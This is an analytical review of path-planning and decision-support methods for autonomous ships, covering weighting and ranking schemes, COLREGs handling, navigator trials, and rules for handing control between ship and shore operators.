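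Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska (2021), in *W-dominance*, give this as one of two objections to weighted averages. The other is that people usually cannot state their weights precisely. Gu and colleagues defend the weighted sum, arguing that preferences change with the weather and that a Pareto search is more likely to get stuck on a path that is only locally best. A weighted sum also produces one path without further input, which an unattended ship needs.

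### The Gdańsk framework

Szłapczyński and Ghaemi's 2019 framework is meant to keep the advantages of a Pareto search without needing a person to choose a path at the end. Its three objectives are collision risk and the extra fuel and time used to avoid other ships. One of its stated aims is to make decisions "without interaction with a human operator". Szłapczyński and Ghaemi estimate that the planner has one to three minutes to find a safe path, which they consider too short to consult anyone during the search.

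The Gdańsk planner treats collision risk as both a constraint and an objective. It discards any path above a risk threshold, however well that path meets the other objectives, and continues to minimise risk among the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, one path has a risk of 0.14 and no delay, and another has a risk of 0.06 and a delay of one minute. The Gdańsk planner would keep both paths for comparison, whereas a planner that used risk only as a constraint would choose the first because it has no delay.

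The planner would treat compliance with the COLREGs as a constraint, measuring how far each path meets the rules and using repair operations to correct violations. The plan covers most of the steering rules, including those for narrow channels, traffic lanes and restricted visibility, which many other methods leave out. The researchers expect the planner to find an acceptable path within one minute. If danger is close, it would ignore fuel and time and minimise only collision risk.

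The most unusual part is a modified dominance rule, which Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska later developed into "w-dominance". The decision-maker gives each objective a range of weights instead of a single weight. In effect, path x eliminates path y if x has the better weighted total for every choice of weights within the ranges.

Suppose the weight for risk lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and the weight for delay between 0.2 and 0.4, with both objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Path x has 0.1 less risk than path y and 0.1 more delay. The lower risk improves x's weighted score relative to y's by at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the extra delay worsens it by at most 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the modified rule eliminates y. Ordinary Pareto dominance would keep both paths. If x had 0.2 more delay, the delay could worsen its relative score by up to 0.08, and the modified rule would also keep both.

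Setting every lower limit to zero gives ordinary Pareto dominance, and shrinking each range to a single value gives an ordinary weighted sum. Narrow ranges speed up the search because the program skips paths that the decision-maker would reject. The framework then uses the same preferences to pick one path from the remaining set. Designers can set the trade-offs to suit the owner's aims for the voyage, so the owner effectively decides before departure how much fuel or time a reduction in collision risk is worth.

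Szłapczyński and Ghaemi's framework was a proposal, which they described in their abstract as the "first stage of research". They simulated only the ship models that the planner would rely on. When they cut a merchant ship's engine speed from 100 to 80 per cent, the engine and propeller settled within tens of seconds, while the ship took several hundred. They also simulated a turning circle for an offshore supply vessel. They reported no solved encounters, Pareto sets or search times. Simulations of two ship models cannot support their conclusion that the method proves multi-objective collision avoidance to be possible.

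The dominance rule had more success in planning ocean voyages. *Preference-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization in ship weather routing* used an early version. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska then added the mature version to more than 40 search algorithms and compared the most promising combination with four established methods, which it outperformed on most of the mathematical test problems they selected. For the 2023 weather-routing study, Szlapczynski and colleagues installed the user's part of their system on the *Monte da Guia*, a ship sailing between Portugal and the Azores. They compared computed routes with GPS tracks from the ship's past voyages and found, in simulation, that the system could improve on the routes the ship had taken.

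In the lead researcher's later work on collision avoidance, a person again chooses the manoeuvre. *Holistic collision avoidance decision support system for watchkeeping deck officers* (Szłapczyński, Szłapczyńska and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that colours possible turns by safety level. The officer picks a turn and sees how long it will remain feasible. The researchers demonstrated the tool on three past encounters in the southern Baltic. It handles only one other ship at a time, and tests with officers were still to come. None of these later studies tests the automatic planner proposed in 2019.

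### The COLREGs as constraints, objectives or priorities

According to an analysis of 513 collisions cited by Zhang and colleagues, violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so a planner clearly has to take the rules into account. The simplest way is to forbid paths that break them. Gu and colleagues classify the encounter and, if their boat has to act, apply these constraints:

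- the boat must pass outside the minimum distance;
- it must turn by at least 15 degrees, so that others notice, and by at most 60;
- it must hold the new heading for a minimum time and, in calm weather, no longer than a maximum;
- the new waypoint must be in water that is deep enough;
- in rough seas, the maximum turn falls to 50, 40 or 30 degrees, depending on the waves.

The COLREGs contain none of these figures. The researchers also read the regulations as requiring a ship to overtake on the starboard side, but Rule 13 requires only that the overtaking ship keep clear and does not specify a side. Their formula permits turns in only one direction, so a lawful path past the other ship's port side never becomes a candidate, even if it is shorter and safer.

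Gu and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and then on a real navigation computer, which received live position reports from ships near Zhoushan in China. The 5.5-metre boat was simulated in both tests. The planner avoided the other ship in the reported head-on and overtaking encounters. Without the depth constraint, its paths left the permitted water. In one head-on run without the depth and weather constraints, the heading changed by as much as 80 degrees, although the planner's normal limit is 60, possibly because the simulated boat overshot its planned turn. The tests also assumed that other ships obey the COLREGs, so they did not cover encounters with ships that break the rules, when a planner most needs an alternative path.

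Firm constraints can make the calculation very fast. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) builds the traffic rules and shallow water into its optimiser as firm constraints. In two simulated encounters at 10 metres per second, the ship stayed at least 552 and 597 metres from other vessels. In the busier encounter, each optimisation took 0.65 milliseconds on average and always less than 6 milliseconds. This leaves an operator plenty of time to review the result, but the optimiser produces only one path, so the operator has no alternatives to compare it with.

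Rules that conflict can't all be treated as constraints. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses from starboard. The ship should hold its course for the first vessel and turn for the second. If both duties are constraints, no path satisfies them. The COLREGs put avoiding collision first but don't specify which of the two duties takes priority.

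Treating compliance as an objective solves that problem, because the planner can always look for the path with the least serious violation. But in a weighted sum, a large enough saving in time or fuel can outweigh a violation. Lercher and colleagues also object that changing a single weight can alter a ship's behaviour in ways hard to predict or audit.

They propose ranking the requirements instead, and leaving some unranked where the law does not rank them. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every requirement on which x does worse, there is a more important one on which x does better. Avoiding collision ranks above both duties in the example, so fulfilling those duties cannot justify a collision. Neither duty ranks above the other, so a path that fulfils only the first and one that fulfils only the second both remain acceptable. A regulator can rank the duties later, or an owner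 can add preferences that decide between the two paths.

Lercher and colleagues proved that such additions can only remove solutions from the lawful set. They tested the method on seven encounters with two to four vessels. In each, they showed that any rule violation was either unavoidable with the available manoeuvres or forced by another requirement of higher or unranked priority. For dividing authority, this method seems better than a weighted sum, because the regulator's priorities stay in force whatever the owner prefers. However, seven encounters is a small sample, and the method requires someone to rank the requirements.

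### Trials on a river

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested COLREGs compliance as a weighted objective on real craft in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*. Teams of small uncrewed boats had to reach simulated swimmers in a 100 by 60 metre area of a river. Each boat repeatedly chose the heading and speed that maximised a weighted sum of preferences for reaching swimmers, following the COLREGs and staying in the area.

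Only the first preference was evolved. Each boat had its own population of 50 small neural networks, which the researchers evolved together over 30,000 simulated missions. A network earned credit for swimmers its team would have missed without that boat, which discouraged two boats from chasing the same swimmer. The researchers wrote the COLREGs preference by hand because the rules are already known. A separate safety filter could override a boat's controls to keep it 13 metres from the other boats.

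They compared the evolved behaviour with a simple hand-designed one that steered towards the centre of the detected swimmers. Eight boats completed three trials with each behaviour. Four boats completed four runs with each, and in two of these a person steered another boat into their way and deliberately broke the right-of-way rules. These are the combined results:

| | Eight boats, evolved | Eight boats, hand-designed | Four boats, evolved | Four boats, hand-designed |
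|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers reached in 300 s | 111 of 120 | 115 of 120 | 73 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Average time to reach all | 503 s | 327 s | 331 s | 304 s |
| Total distance | 6,948 m | 8,672 m | 5,010 m | 4,957 m |
| Close encounters (under 8 m) | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Near misses (under 4 m) | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Boats leaving the area | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

No boats collided. The evolved team of eight travelled 20 per cent less distance and had fewer near misses, but it was slower in every trial, and almost half its boats left the area. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the objective of reaching swimmers sometimes overrode the weighted preference for staying inside. Boats also repeatedly broke the 13-metre limit, coming within 8 metres of each other. The filter relied on a simplified model of how the boats move, which left out the river's currents.

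Both teams used the same COLREGs preference and safety filter in every run, so the river trials cannot show how much either contributed. To test the COLREGs preference more directly, the researchers simulated 12 boats, eight of which only added traffic. They trained a new team without the preference, then raised its weight in steps of 10 per cent and ran 50 missions at each setting. The evolved team could rescue more swimmers by accepting more near misses, and it outperformed the hand-designed behaviour on both measures. The researchers suggest changing the weight during a mission, for instance when time is running out. Whoever controls the weight would decide how much collision risk a rescue justifies, but would not choose individual paths.

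### Letting the operator question the limits

An operator who picks one of three paths has authority over that choice but not over the encoding, constraints and weight ranges that excluded all the others. Some exclusions are clearly right, such as ruling out paths across a shoal. Others reflect a designer's convenience or a doubtful reading of a rule, and the operator could not tell the difference from the screen.

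A planner could reveal some of these exclusions by searching twice, once with the normal limits and once with one of them relaxed. Suppose every path inside the approved route corridor adds at least 14 minutes, but one that leaves it by 200 metres adds only 5. The master could then judge whether staying in the corridor justifies the extra nine minutes. If each search takes one minute, as Szłapczyński and Ghaemi hope, there is time for this when two ships are 12 minutes from collision, but not when a fishing boat turns across the bow.

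## Choosing one path: whose weights count

A search can return dozens of good paths, too many for a shore operator to study in a few minutes. Ranking software can narrow this Pareto set before anyone looks at it. The ranking depends on weights, which may come from the operator, the owner, or a formula that doesn't use anyone's preferences.

### The NTNU shortlist

A system from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) uses both a person's weights and a formula's, and leaves the last step to the operator. According to *A decision support system for autonomous ship trajectory planning* (2023), it works as follows:

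1. The system draws a safety zone around the ship. The zone changes with the situation and takes account of how the ship manoeuvres and what might fail on board.
2. A particle-swarm search produces a Pareto set of paths.
3. Two multi-criteria methods rank the set. MOORA uses weights that reflect the user's preferences, while entropy weighting calculates weights from the paths themselves.
4. A clustering method sorts the paths into groups of similar ones and takes a representative of each group.
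5. The operator receives the representatives together with the highest-ranked paths, and chooses one.

The search minimises five objectives: intrusion into the safety zone, consecutive speed changes, path length, deviation from the original plan, and deviation from the original arrival time. It also accounts for wind, currents, tides, the shape of narrow channels and the depth of water under the keel. The depth calculation includes squat, the tendency of a moving ship to sit lower in shallow water.

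Clustering is useful because the best-scoring paths are often nearly identical. Suppose a search returns 60 paths past an anchorage, of which 45 pass to the north, 12 pass to the south and 3 slow down and wait. The five highest-ranked paths might all pass to the north, a few metres apart. With clustering, the operator also sees a southern path and a waiting one. The weights then have less influence on the shortlist, because it includes a path from each cluster even if that path scores badly.

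Intrusion into the safety zone is an objective here, so a path that intrudes slightly can stay in the Pareto set if it is shorter than the others. The operator may therefore have to choose between a clear path and a shorter one that intrudes, which is harder than choosing among paths that are all clear.

The researchers evaluated the system in three scenarios and concluded that it plans trajectories effectively. They left out moving obstacles, so the evaluation covers navigating around fixed hazards but not avoiding other ships. In traffic, the shortlist would also go out of date. If an operator takes two minutes to choose a path while another ship closes at 30 knots, the two ships will be a nautical mile nearer by then, and the planner has to check that the path is still safe.

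### Ranking paths with MOORA

MOORA stands for Multi-Objective Optimization by Ratio Analysis. The method first puts all objectives on a common scale, since a risk index and a delay in minutes cannot simply be added. Let x_ij be the result of path i on objective j. In the standard version,

r_ij = x_ij / √(Σ x_kj²), summing over all paths k

S_i = Σ w_j r_ij, summing over all objectives j

When every objective is to be minimised, the path with the lowest S_i ranks first. An objective to be maximised would enter the sum with a minus sign.

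The three paths past the fishing boats make a convenient test. Path A has a risk index of 0.10, a delay of 14 minutes and 2 minutes of operator time. The figures are 0.20, 6 and 4 for B, and 0.12, 5 and 15 for C. For risk, the divisor is √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.12²) = 0.254, so A's risk of 0.10 becomes 0.39. Doing the same for the other objectives and applying three sets of weights gives these scores:

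| Weights for risk, delay and operator time | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.437 | 0.599 | 0.538 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.628 | 0.433 | 0.473 | B |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.441 | C |

Each of the three paths ranks first under some set of weights that looks reasonable, so once the planner has found them, whoever sets the weights in effect chooses the path. A cautious master might choose the first set, an owner with a berth booked might choose the second, and the third would suit a remote operations centre with staff to spare.

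A set of weights is easier to judge when it is expressed as an exchange rate between risk and delay. Reducing the risk index by 0.01 justifies about 1.9 minutes of delay under the first set and about 13 seconds under the second. An interface that displayed these rates would give operators a much better idea of what the weights mean.

Even with fixed weights, adding a path can change the ranking of the others, because MOORA scales each objective using all the paths in the set. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 0.485 and beats C, which scores 0.522. A fourth path, which an operator steers from shore throughout, has a risk of 0.09, a delay of 4 minutes and 60 minutes of operator time. Adding it lowers C's score to 0.362 but A's only to 0.446, so C moves into first place. The new path doesn't win, but its 60 minutes increase the figure by which operator time is divided, so C's 15 minutes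 add less to its score. A designer can prevent this by dividing each objective by a fixed reference value, such as the longest acceptable delay, instead of a figure calculated from the current set.

The choice of ranking method matters too. *A multi-objective optimization framework for reducing the impact of ship noise* (2024) uses an evolutionary search to find speeds along a fixed route that trade underwater noise against fuel, and then ranks the whole Pareto set with a method called TOPSIS. TOPSIS combines the best result on each objective into an imaginary ideal path and the worst results into an imaginary worst path. It then scores each real path by

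distance from the worst / (distance from the ideal + distance from the worst)

A higher score is better. With equal weights on all three objectives, MOORA puts A narrowly ahead of B, by 0.465 to 0.473, while TOPSIS puts B ahead, by 0.67 to 0.62. TOPSIS calculates straight-line distances from squared gaps, so A's one large weakness, its 14-minute delay, counts more heavily. Neither ranking is wrong, but by picking the method, the designer has also chosen between a safe path and one with twice the risk, probably without knowing it.

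### Weights that nobody chose

Entropy weighting removes the need to ask anyone for preferences. It gives the most weight to the objective on which the options differ most. For m paths, the calculation is

p_ij = x_ij / Σ x_kj, summing over all paths k

E_j = −(1 / ln m) × Σ p_ij ln p_ij, summing over all paths i

w_j = (1 − E_j) / Σ (1 − E_k), summing over all objectives k

Here p_ij is path i's share of the total for objective j, and E_j is the entropy, which measures how evenly the paths share that total. If all paths have the same risk, the entropy for risk is 1 and its weight is 0. For paths A, B and C, the results are:

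| | Risk | Delay | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| B's share | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| C's share | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Entropy | 0.958 | 0.900 | 0.710 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Risk gets the smallest weight because it varies least among these three paths, regardless of how much a collision matters. Operator time gets two-thirds of the weight, mainly because path C needs so much of it.

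With these weights, MOORA ranks A just ahead of B, by 0.326 to 0.334. A is the safest path, but it ranks first because it needs the least operator time. If A needed three minutes of operator attention instead of two, the recalculated weights would put B first, even though B carries twice the risk.

The weights also change when the search finds a new path. If it adds a dangerous path with a risk of 0.60, a delay of 4 minutes and 4 minutes of operator time, the weight for risk rises from 0.10 to 0.39, even though nobody's view of safety has changed.

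Entropy weighting is easier to defend for decisions that people have time to check. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) describes a study that clustered the regions where accidents happened and assessed candidate ports with entropy-weighted TOPSIS. A planner who disagrees with such a ranking can take a week to check it. In the NTNU system, entropy weighting only adds paths to a list, and the operator can ignore them. If an unattended ship used it to choose its own path, there would be no operator to reject the choice.

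### A safety limit before the ranking

One remedy is to remove unsafe paths before ranking the rest. A limit of 0.15 on the risk index excludes B, so the choice under the weights that emphasise schedule (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) changes from B to C. The owner can still favour punctuality, but only among paths that meet the limit.

Such a limit is far better than relying on a large enough weight for risk, but it has weaknesses. The first is that risk may then have almost no effect on the ranking. A and C have similar risks, so entropy weighting applied to those two alone gives risk a weight of about 0.01. This is acceptable only if the difference between risks of 0.10 and 0.12 is unimportant. A designer who thinks it matters also has to set a minimum weight for risk.

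A limit also accepts a path with a risk of 0.149 and rejects one at 0.151, even if the planner cannot estimate risk that precisely. One response is to check the limit under several predictions and use the worst result. Szlapczynski and colleagues do this in their weather-routing system, using a set of equally probable forecasts. The system averages voyage time and fuel consumption over all the forecasts, but it rejects a route if wave height or any ship-motion risk exceeds its threshold in even one of them.

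With a requirement this strict, a single pessimistic forecast can exclude a route that would be safe under all the others. A stricter limit also makes it more likely that no path remains. The planner then needs a fallback or a person, so tightening the limit may also add to the shore operators' work.

### Sharing the weights between people

An owner, a master and a shore operator may all have a legitimate say in the weights. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) shows one way to combine such views, using the example of a tool that assigns commercial projects to a fleet of about 30 vessels. The operations team gives cost a weight of 0.9 and completion time 0.1, while the commercial team gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Each team has a "global weight", or share of the decision, of 0.5, so an ordinary weighted sum would give cost 0.55 and time 0.45.

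The same arrangement would work for a ship's path. Suppose the master weights risk, delay and operator time at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the owner weights them at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The master's first choice is A and the owner's is B. With equal shares, MOORA selects C, the second choice of both.

| Master's share of the decision | Selected path |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.40 | B |
| About 0.40 to 0.61 | C |
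| Above about 0.61 | A |

The share is a direct numerical measure of authority, and changing it over a fairly narrow range changes the path. Under the MASS Code, the master is responsible for the ship, yet at a share of 0.39 the master would be responsible for a decision that the owner's weights had determined. A safety limit that the owner's weights cannot affect would reduce this problem.

### A dial for risk appetite

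Three weights and a share are a lot to set during an encounter. A simpler control is risk appetite, how much risk the decision-maker will accept in return for other benefits. RA-CADMS, a collision-avoidance system from 2021, uses such a setting to take human preference into account.

A hypothetical planner could have a dial with three positions that move the risk limit and leave the weights alone. If the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the dial works like this:

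| Setting | Highest permitted risk index | Paths left | Selected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.10 | A | A |
| Normal | 0.15 | A and C | C |
| Bold | 0.20 | A, B and C | B |

An operator can understand and change such a dial in seconds, and an investigator can later see which setting was in force. However, the dial hides much of the trade-off between settings. Moving from "normal" to "bold" raises the risk index of the selected path from 0.12 to 0.20, adds a minute of delay and saves 11 minutes of operator time. A tired operator might choose "bold" just to save that time, so the owner should probably decide in advance who may use each setting, and the flag state may want to approve the risk limits behind them.

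### Preferences inside the search

MOORA, TOPSIS and entropy weighting work on paths that the search has already found. Szlapczynski and colleagues instead apply preferences during the search, using an algorithm called w-MOEA/D. It combines the weight ranges of w-dominance with MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm that splits the search into many directions, each with its own weights.

Before the search begins, the user turns objectives and safety limits on or off, sets the thresholds, and gives each objective a range of weights. The ranges imply a rate of exchange. An improvement of one unit in objective i can justify at most

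lowest weight for i / highest weight for j

units of worsening in objective j. With a weight of at least 0.4 for risk and at most 0.2 for operator time, one unit less risk justifies up to two units more operator time.

In the fishing-boat example, each objective is rescaled so that the best of the three paths gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Suppose the weight for risk lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for delay between 0.2 and 0.4, and for operator time between 0.1 and 0.2. Path C has 0.80 less risk and 0.11 less delay than B but needs 0.85 more operator time. Compared with B, the lower risk and delay reduce C's weighted score by at least 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.34, while the extra operator time raises it by at most 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. C therefore beats B for every permitted set of weights, so B is eliminated. Neither A nor C beats the other throughout the ranges, so both remain.

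Searching within narrow ranges makes it harder for an operator to change their mind afterwards. After a full Pareto search, the software can rank the same paths again with new weights almost instantly, but a narrow search may not have generated path B, and finding it requires another search. This matters little on an ocean voyage, but in an encounter with 12 minutes left, there may be no time to search again with different ranges.

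Software can also learn preferences from what people choose. *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (2024) presents a system for planning missions with several drones. Operators describe the importance of each criterion in words, and the system uses these profiles to rank the plans, filters the list by comparing plans with each other, and leaves the final selection to the operator. The researchers suggest updating the profiles from those selections in future. This could make the ranking more useful. But if operators tend to take the first plan because it is first, the system will treat those selections as evidence of what they want, which could reinforce its existing ranking.

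### What the operator gets to see

Systems differ widely in how much choice they give operators. In a bridge-simulator experiment by Madsen and colleagues, seven deck-officer students saw one suggested route. The NTNU system offers a shortlist. The colour-coded display by Szłapczyński and colleagues shows the whole range of possible turns.

The coloured display leaves the officer the most authority, although other people's preferences still shape what it shows. Szłapczyński and colleagues surveyed navigators about when they would want to take evasive action, and the tool uses their answers to judge how urgent an encounter is. An officer who prefers to act earlier than those navigators would have to notice the difference and allow for it. A shortlist can also include longer manoeuvres in heavier traffic, which would be hard to show as colours.

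Explanations might help an operator judge a path that software has selected. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* tests explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative. The planner adds up separate costs for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, and changes of course and speed. The interface then shows which of these costs the proposed manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative. For example, it might show that the proposed turn leaves a larger gap to the other ship.

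This keeps the explanation short, but it is always one-sided because the method considers only costs on which the proposed path is better. If a planner proposed path A over path B, the explanation could include that A halves the risk but would omit that A takes eight minutes longer. The interface lists the course and speed of each option, so an attentive officer could work out some of what is missing. An operator choosing between two Pareto-optimal paths needs to know how each is worse than the other, and the explanation could include that in one more line.

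### Nineteen navigators and a manoeuvre adviser

The most detailed evidence on how navigators treat machine suggestions comes from *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The study tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system by the marine-equipment company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed, and its "play ahead" function simulates how the traffic would develop. AIM assumes that other ships hold their course and speed.

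The 19 participants included officers, pilots, instructors and seven final-year students. Each took part in three scenarios of about 25 minutes, set near Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland. Every scenario involved three ships, each with a participant on its simulated bridge. Participants used AIM in some scenarios and only their normal equipment in others, which gave 33 trials with suggestions and 30 without. The researchers then interviewed them in groups.

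Most participants liked AIM, and many valued "play ahead" most because it showed them the consequences of a manoeuvre. They described the system as a "co-pilot", a "thought checker" and an "option generator". They also called it a "black box" and found it blunt, because it assessed each encounter from their own ship's position without accounting for how the other ships might have to respond to each other.

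Navigators usually criticised AIM and quickly stopped using it when an early suggestion conflicted with their own plan, but they were more tolerant of later conflicts if the early suggestions had matched it. Early agreement seems to have made them trust later advice more, regardless of its quality. A few easy encounters could therefore make an operator less critical just before a difficult one.

The settings affected this too. AIM bases its suggestions on a minimum passing distance and a time to the closest point of approach, which experts set to 0.5 nautical miles and 20 to 24 minutes for the study. A longer time setting makes suggestions appear earlier. If a suggestion appears before the navigator has formed a plan, it may become the plan. The person who chose the time setting would then have had more influence on the manoeuvre than the navigator realises.

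Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) report on the same experiment in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*. They explain that AIM offers a primary suggestion with alternatives, and they compared the navigators' plans with AIM's suggestions and the ships' actual tracks.

The favourable reception is limited evidence for the system. Before the experiment, 15 of the 19 participants already had a positive or very positive attitude to automated decision support, and the other four were neutral. The weather was perfect, no scenario had more than three ships, and AIM's suggestions agreed with the navigators most of the time. The interviews recorded what navigators thought of the system but did not measure whether they chose better manoeuvres with it. The navigators were also on a simulated bridge with one ship to look after. A shore operator with several ships would have less time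 to form a plan before reading the machine's.

### Newer trials

In the 2026 study of explanations, four experienced deck officers supervised a simulated boat in four encounters and could either accept the proposed manoeuvre or take control. All four accepted it in both encounters with a single vessel. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. One officer also declined in the other multi-vessel encounter.

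The three refusals suggest that experienced officers do not accept a proposal just because it comes with reasons. The menu lacked the action they wanted because that action depended on an agreement with the other vessels, which the planner could not make. Changing the weights would not have helped. The useful choice was to reject every option and take over, which an operator can do only with working communications and enough time.

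Three of the four officers also wanted to select the alternative themselves, which the researchers had picked in advance. One suggested that the system could offer a first option for the supervisor to keep or replace. The officers found the comparisons helpful, but their answers indicated that explanations added to their workload. One ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the drawn path was clear enough. Participants could pause and rewind the video, so the study cannot show whether they would have had time to read the explanations at sea.

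A larger experiment supports the general idea of showing navigators how a system reasons. In the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators used interfaces for autonomous collision avoidance that presented layers of this information. It affected their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the ship).

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, studied how people respond to a machine's decision. In their online survey, 66 respondents, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, assessed images of two encounters. They then saw the images again with a simulated assistant's decision and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. Respondents mostly disagreed that they had changed their intention after seeing the assistant. Their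 trust in it was moderate and did not differ significantly between the simple encounter and the crowded one.

The respondents had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant's decisions were always correct and their own answers generally matched the expected ones. The result therefore does not prove that navigators keep their independence. Several respondents worried about over-reliance in the long run, and one wrote that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations". If that happened, future operators would still have the final choice but would be less able to recognise a bad list.

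None of these three studies deliberately ranked a poor path above a better one. Such a trial could use paths A, B and C with entropy weights. Half the operators would see a list with A first. The other half would see a list with B first, which is the ranking the formula gives if A takes one more minute of operator time. If many in the second group chose B, the formula would be determining the choice, even though an operator made the selection.

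## When control passes between ship and shore

The shore operator has to take control of the ship after rejecting every path on the list, or when the planner finds no acceptable path. Both cases need a rule for when to transfer control. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as calling the shore whenever the risk index exceeds 0.15, but this doesn't account for whether the operator could do better or act in time. More elaborate methods grade the planner's competence, compare the risks of the control modes, or optimise the switch itself.

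### Nine levels and a conversion point

Zhang and Furusho (2017), in *Conversion Timing of Seafarer's Decision-making for Unmanned Ship Navigation*, proposed a graded threshold for fleets of unmanned container ships. The two researchers, from Kobe University, wanted to balance the ship's limited abilities against the limited capacity of the people ashore. Their model puts the onboard system at one of nine levels of "automaticity":

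| Level | What the onboard system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; people do all the work |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list |
| 4 | Proposes the best option but cannot act on it |
| 5 | Can decide by itself, but usually needs a seafarer's agreement to act |
| 6 | Acts by itself and sends some uncertain data ashore for the record |
| 7–9 | Recognises when control should change, and acts without people |

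The fifth level is the conversion point, above which the ship decides and below which shore operators do. The level can change at any moment, and it falls when the ship meets something entirely new.

Zhang and Furusho describe a container ship tracking three vessels. The first, a large ship, stays in view throughout, so the onboard system can follow its normal collision-avoidance procedure. The second, a sailing boat, passes behind an obstruction. The system estimates the boat's position from its last course and speed, then checks the estimate when the boat reappears. The third, another sailing boat, goes behind the obstruction and does not come out, perhaps because it has started fishing. The system has no past data that helps with this case, so control passes to the shore. The researchers represent each vessel with a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation moves between states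 (here detected, tracked, analysed and lost) with probabilities that depend on the ship's actions.

The example explains the idea but does not test it. Zhang and Furusho give no formula for turning tracking data into a level. They also give each vessel its own level without explaining what happens when the levels differ. A ship can follow only one course at a time, so presumably the lowest level would have to apply.

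The missing sailing boat also shows a weakness in having the ship call the shore when it lacks information. The operator sees the same sensor data and doesn't know where the boat is either. Someone who knows the local fishing grounds might guess better, but the safest first response is probably to slow down, which the ship can do without asking.

Zhang and Furusho expect the conversion point to move. At first, the ships would refer most decisions to the shore. As they gathered training data, the onboard system would improve until it made decisions as well as a seafarer. Zhang and Furusho conclude that the model can easily reduce the workload ashore, but they only outlined an application and did not measure workload.

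### Comparing the risk of each mode

A planner's uncertainty is a reason to call the shore only if the shore would do better. Fan, Montewka and Zhang (2022), in *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation*, therefore compare the same accident under different control modes. They distinguish four:

- manual control by a crew on board;
- remote control from the shore;
- autonomous control;
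- fail-to-safe, in which the ship halts and carries out a contingency plan.

An autonomous ship requests remote control when it needs human support and resumes control when it no longer does. If the connection fails or nobody responds in a critical situation, the ship enters fail-to-safe mode. Fan and colleagues regard this mode as a last resort and compare only the other three.

Their method works as follows:

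1. The researchers studied 65 groundings near the port of Shenzhen between 2007 and 2013, and extracted 15 kinds of failure, such as an inadequate lookout.
2. They worked out what could cause each failure in each mode. An inadequate lookout might come from a crew member's mistake under manual control, from too much trust in the data under remote control, and from a broken sensor under autonomous control.
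3. Experts scored each failure in each mode from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The researchers collected 27 valid questionnaires at a maritime conference in 2019.
4. For each score, the researchers took the lowest and highest answers, divided them by 10 and multiplied the three ranges together.
5. They combined the results along the path that led to the accident, and ranked the modes.

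For example, three experts rated a failure to anticipate conditions at sea under manual control. Their ratings ranged from 3 to 8 for occurrence, 5 to 10 for severity and 3 to 8 for detection. The risk score is the product of the three ratings after each is divided by 10, so it ranges from 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045 to 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The fifth step combines the failures' scores according to how the failures are related. If one failure leads to the next and they are closely linked, the sequence gets the highest of their scores. If the failures occur side by side and are only weakly linked, the step multiplies their scores, because the accident happens only if all of them occur.

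Fan and colleagues demonstrate this on the *Universal Mk 2008*, a high-speed craft that hit a breakwater at 34 knots in a squall with 131 passengers aboard. They treat bad weather, a poor lookout and a wrong estimate of position as one closely linked sequence, and mishandling as a separate failure. Under manual control, the sequence scores [0.027, 0.576] and the mishandling scores [0.112, 0.810], giving a product of about [0.003, 0.467].

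| Mode | Risk score | Ranking value (higher is riskier) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.003–0.467 | 0.450 |
| Remote | 0.002–0.159 | 0.353 |
| Autonomous | 0.000–0.026 | 0.196 |

The ranges overlap, so the method estimates how likely one is to exceed another. For ranges A and B,

p(A ≥ B) = 1 − (top of B − bottom of A) / (width of A + width of B)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For manual against remote control, this gives 1 − 0.156/0.621, or about 0.75.

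Across the 65 cases, most groundings in channels scored lower under remote or autonomous control than under manual control, for every type of ship. The control mode made no difference in three cases with extreme weather, and changing it is unlikely to save a ship from a typhoon.

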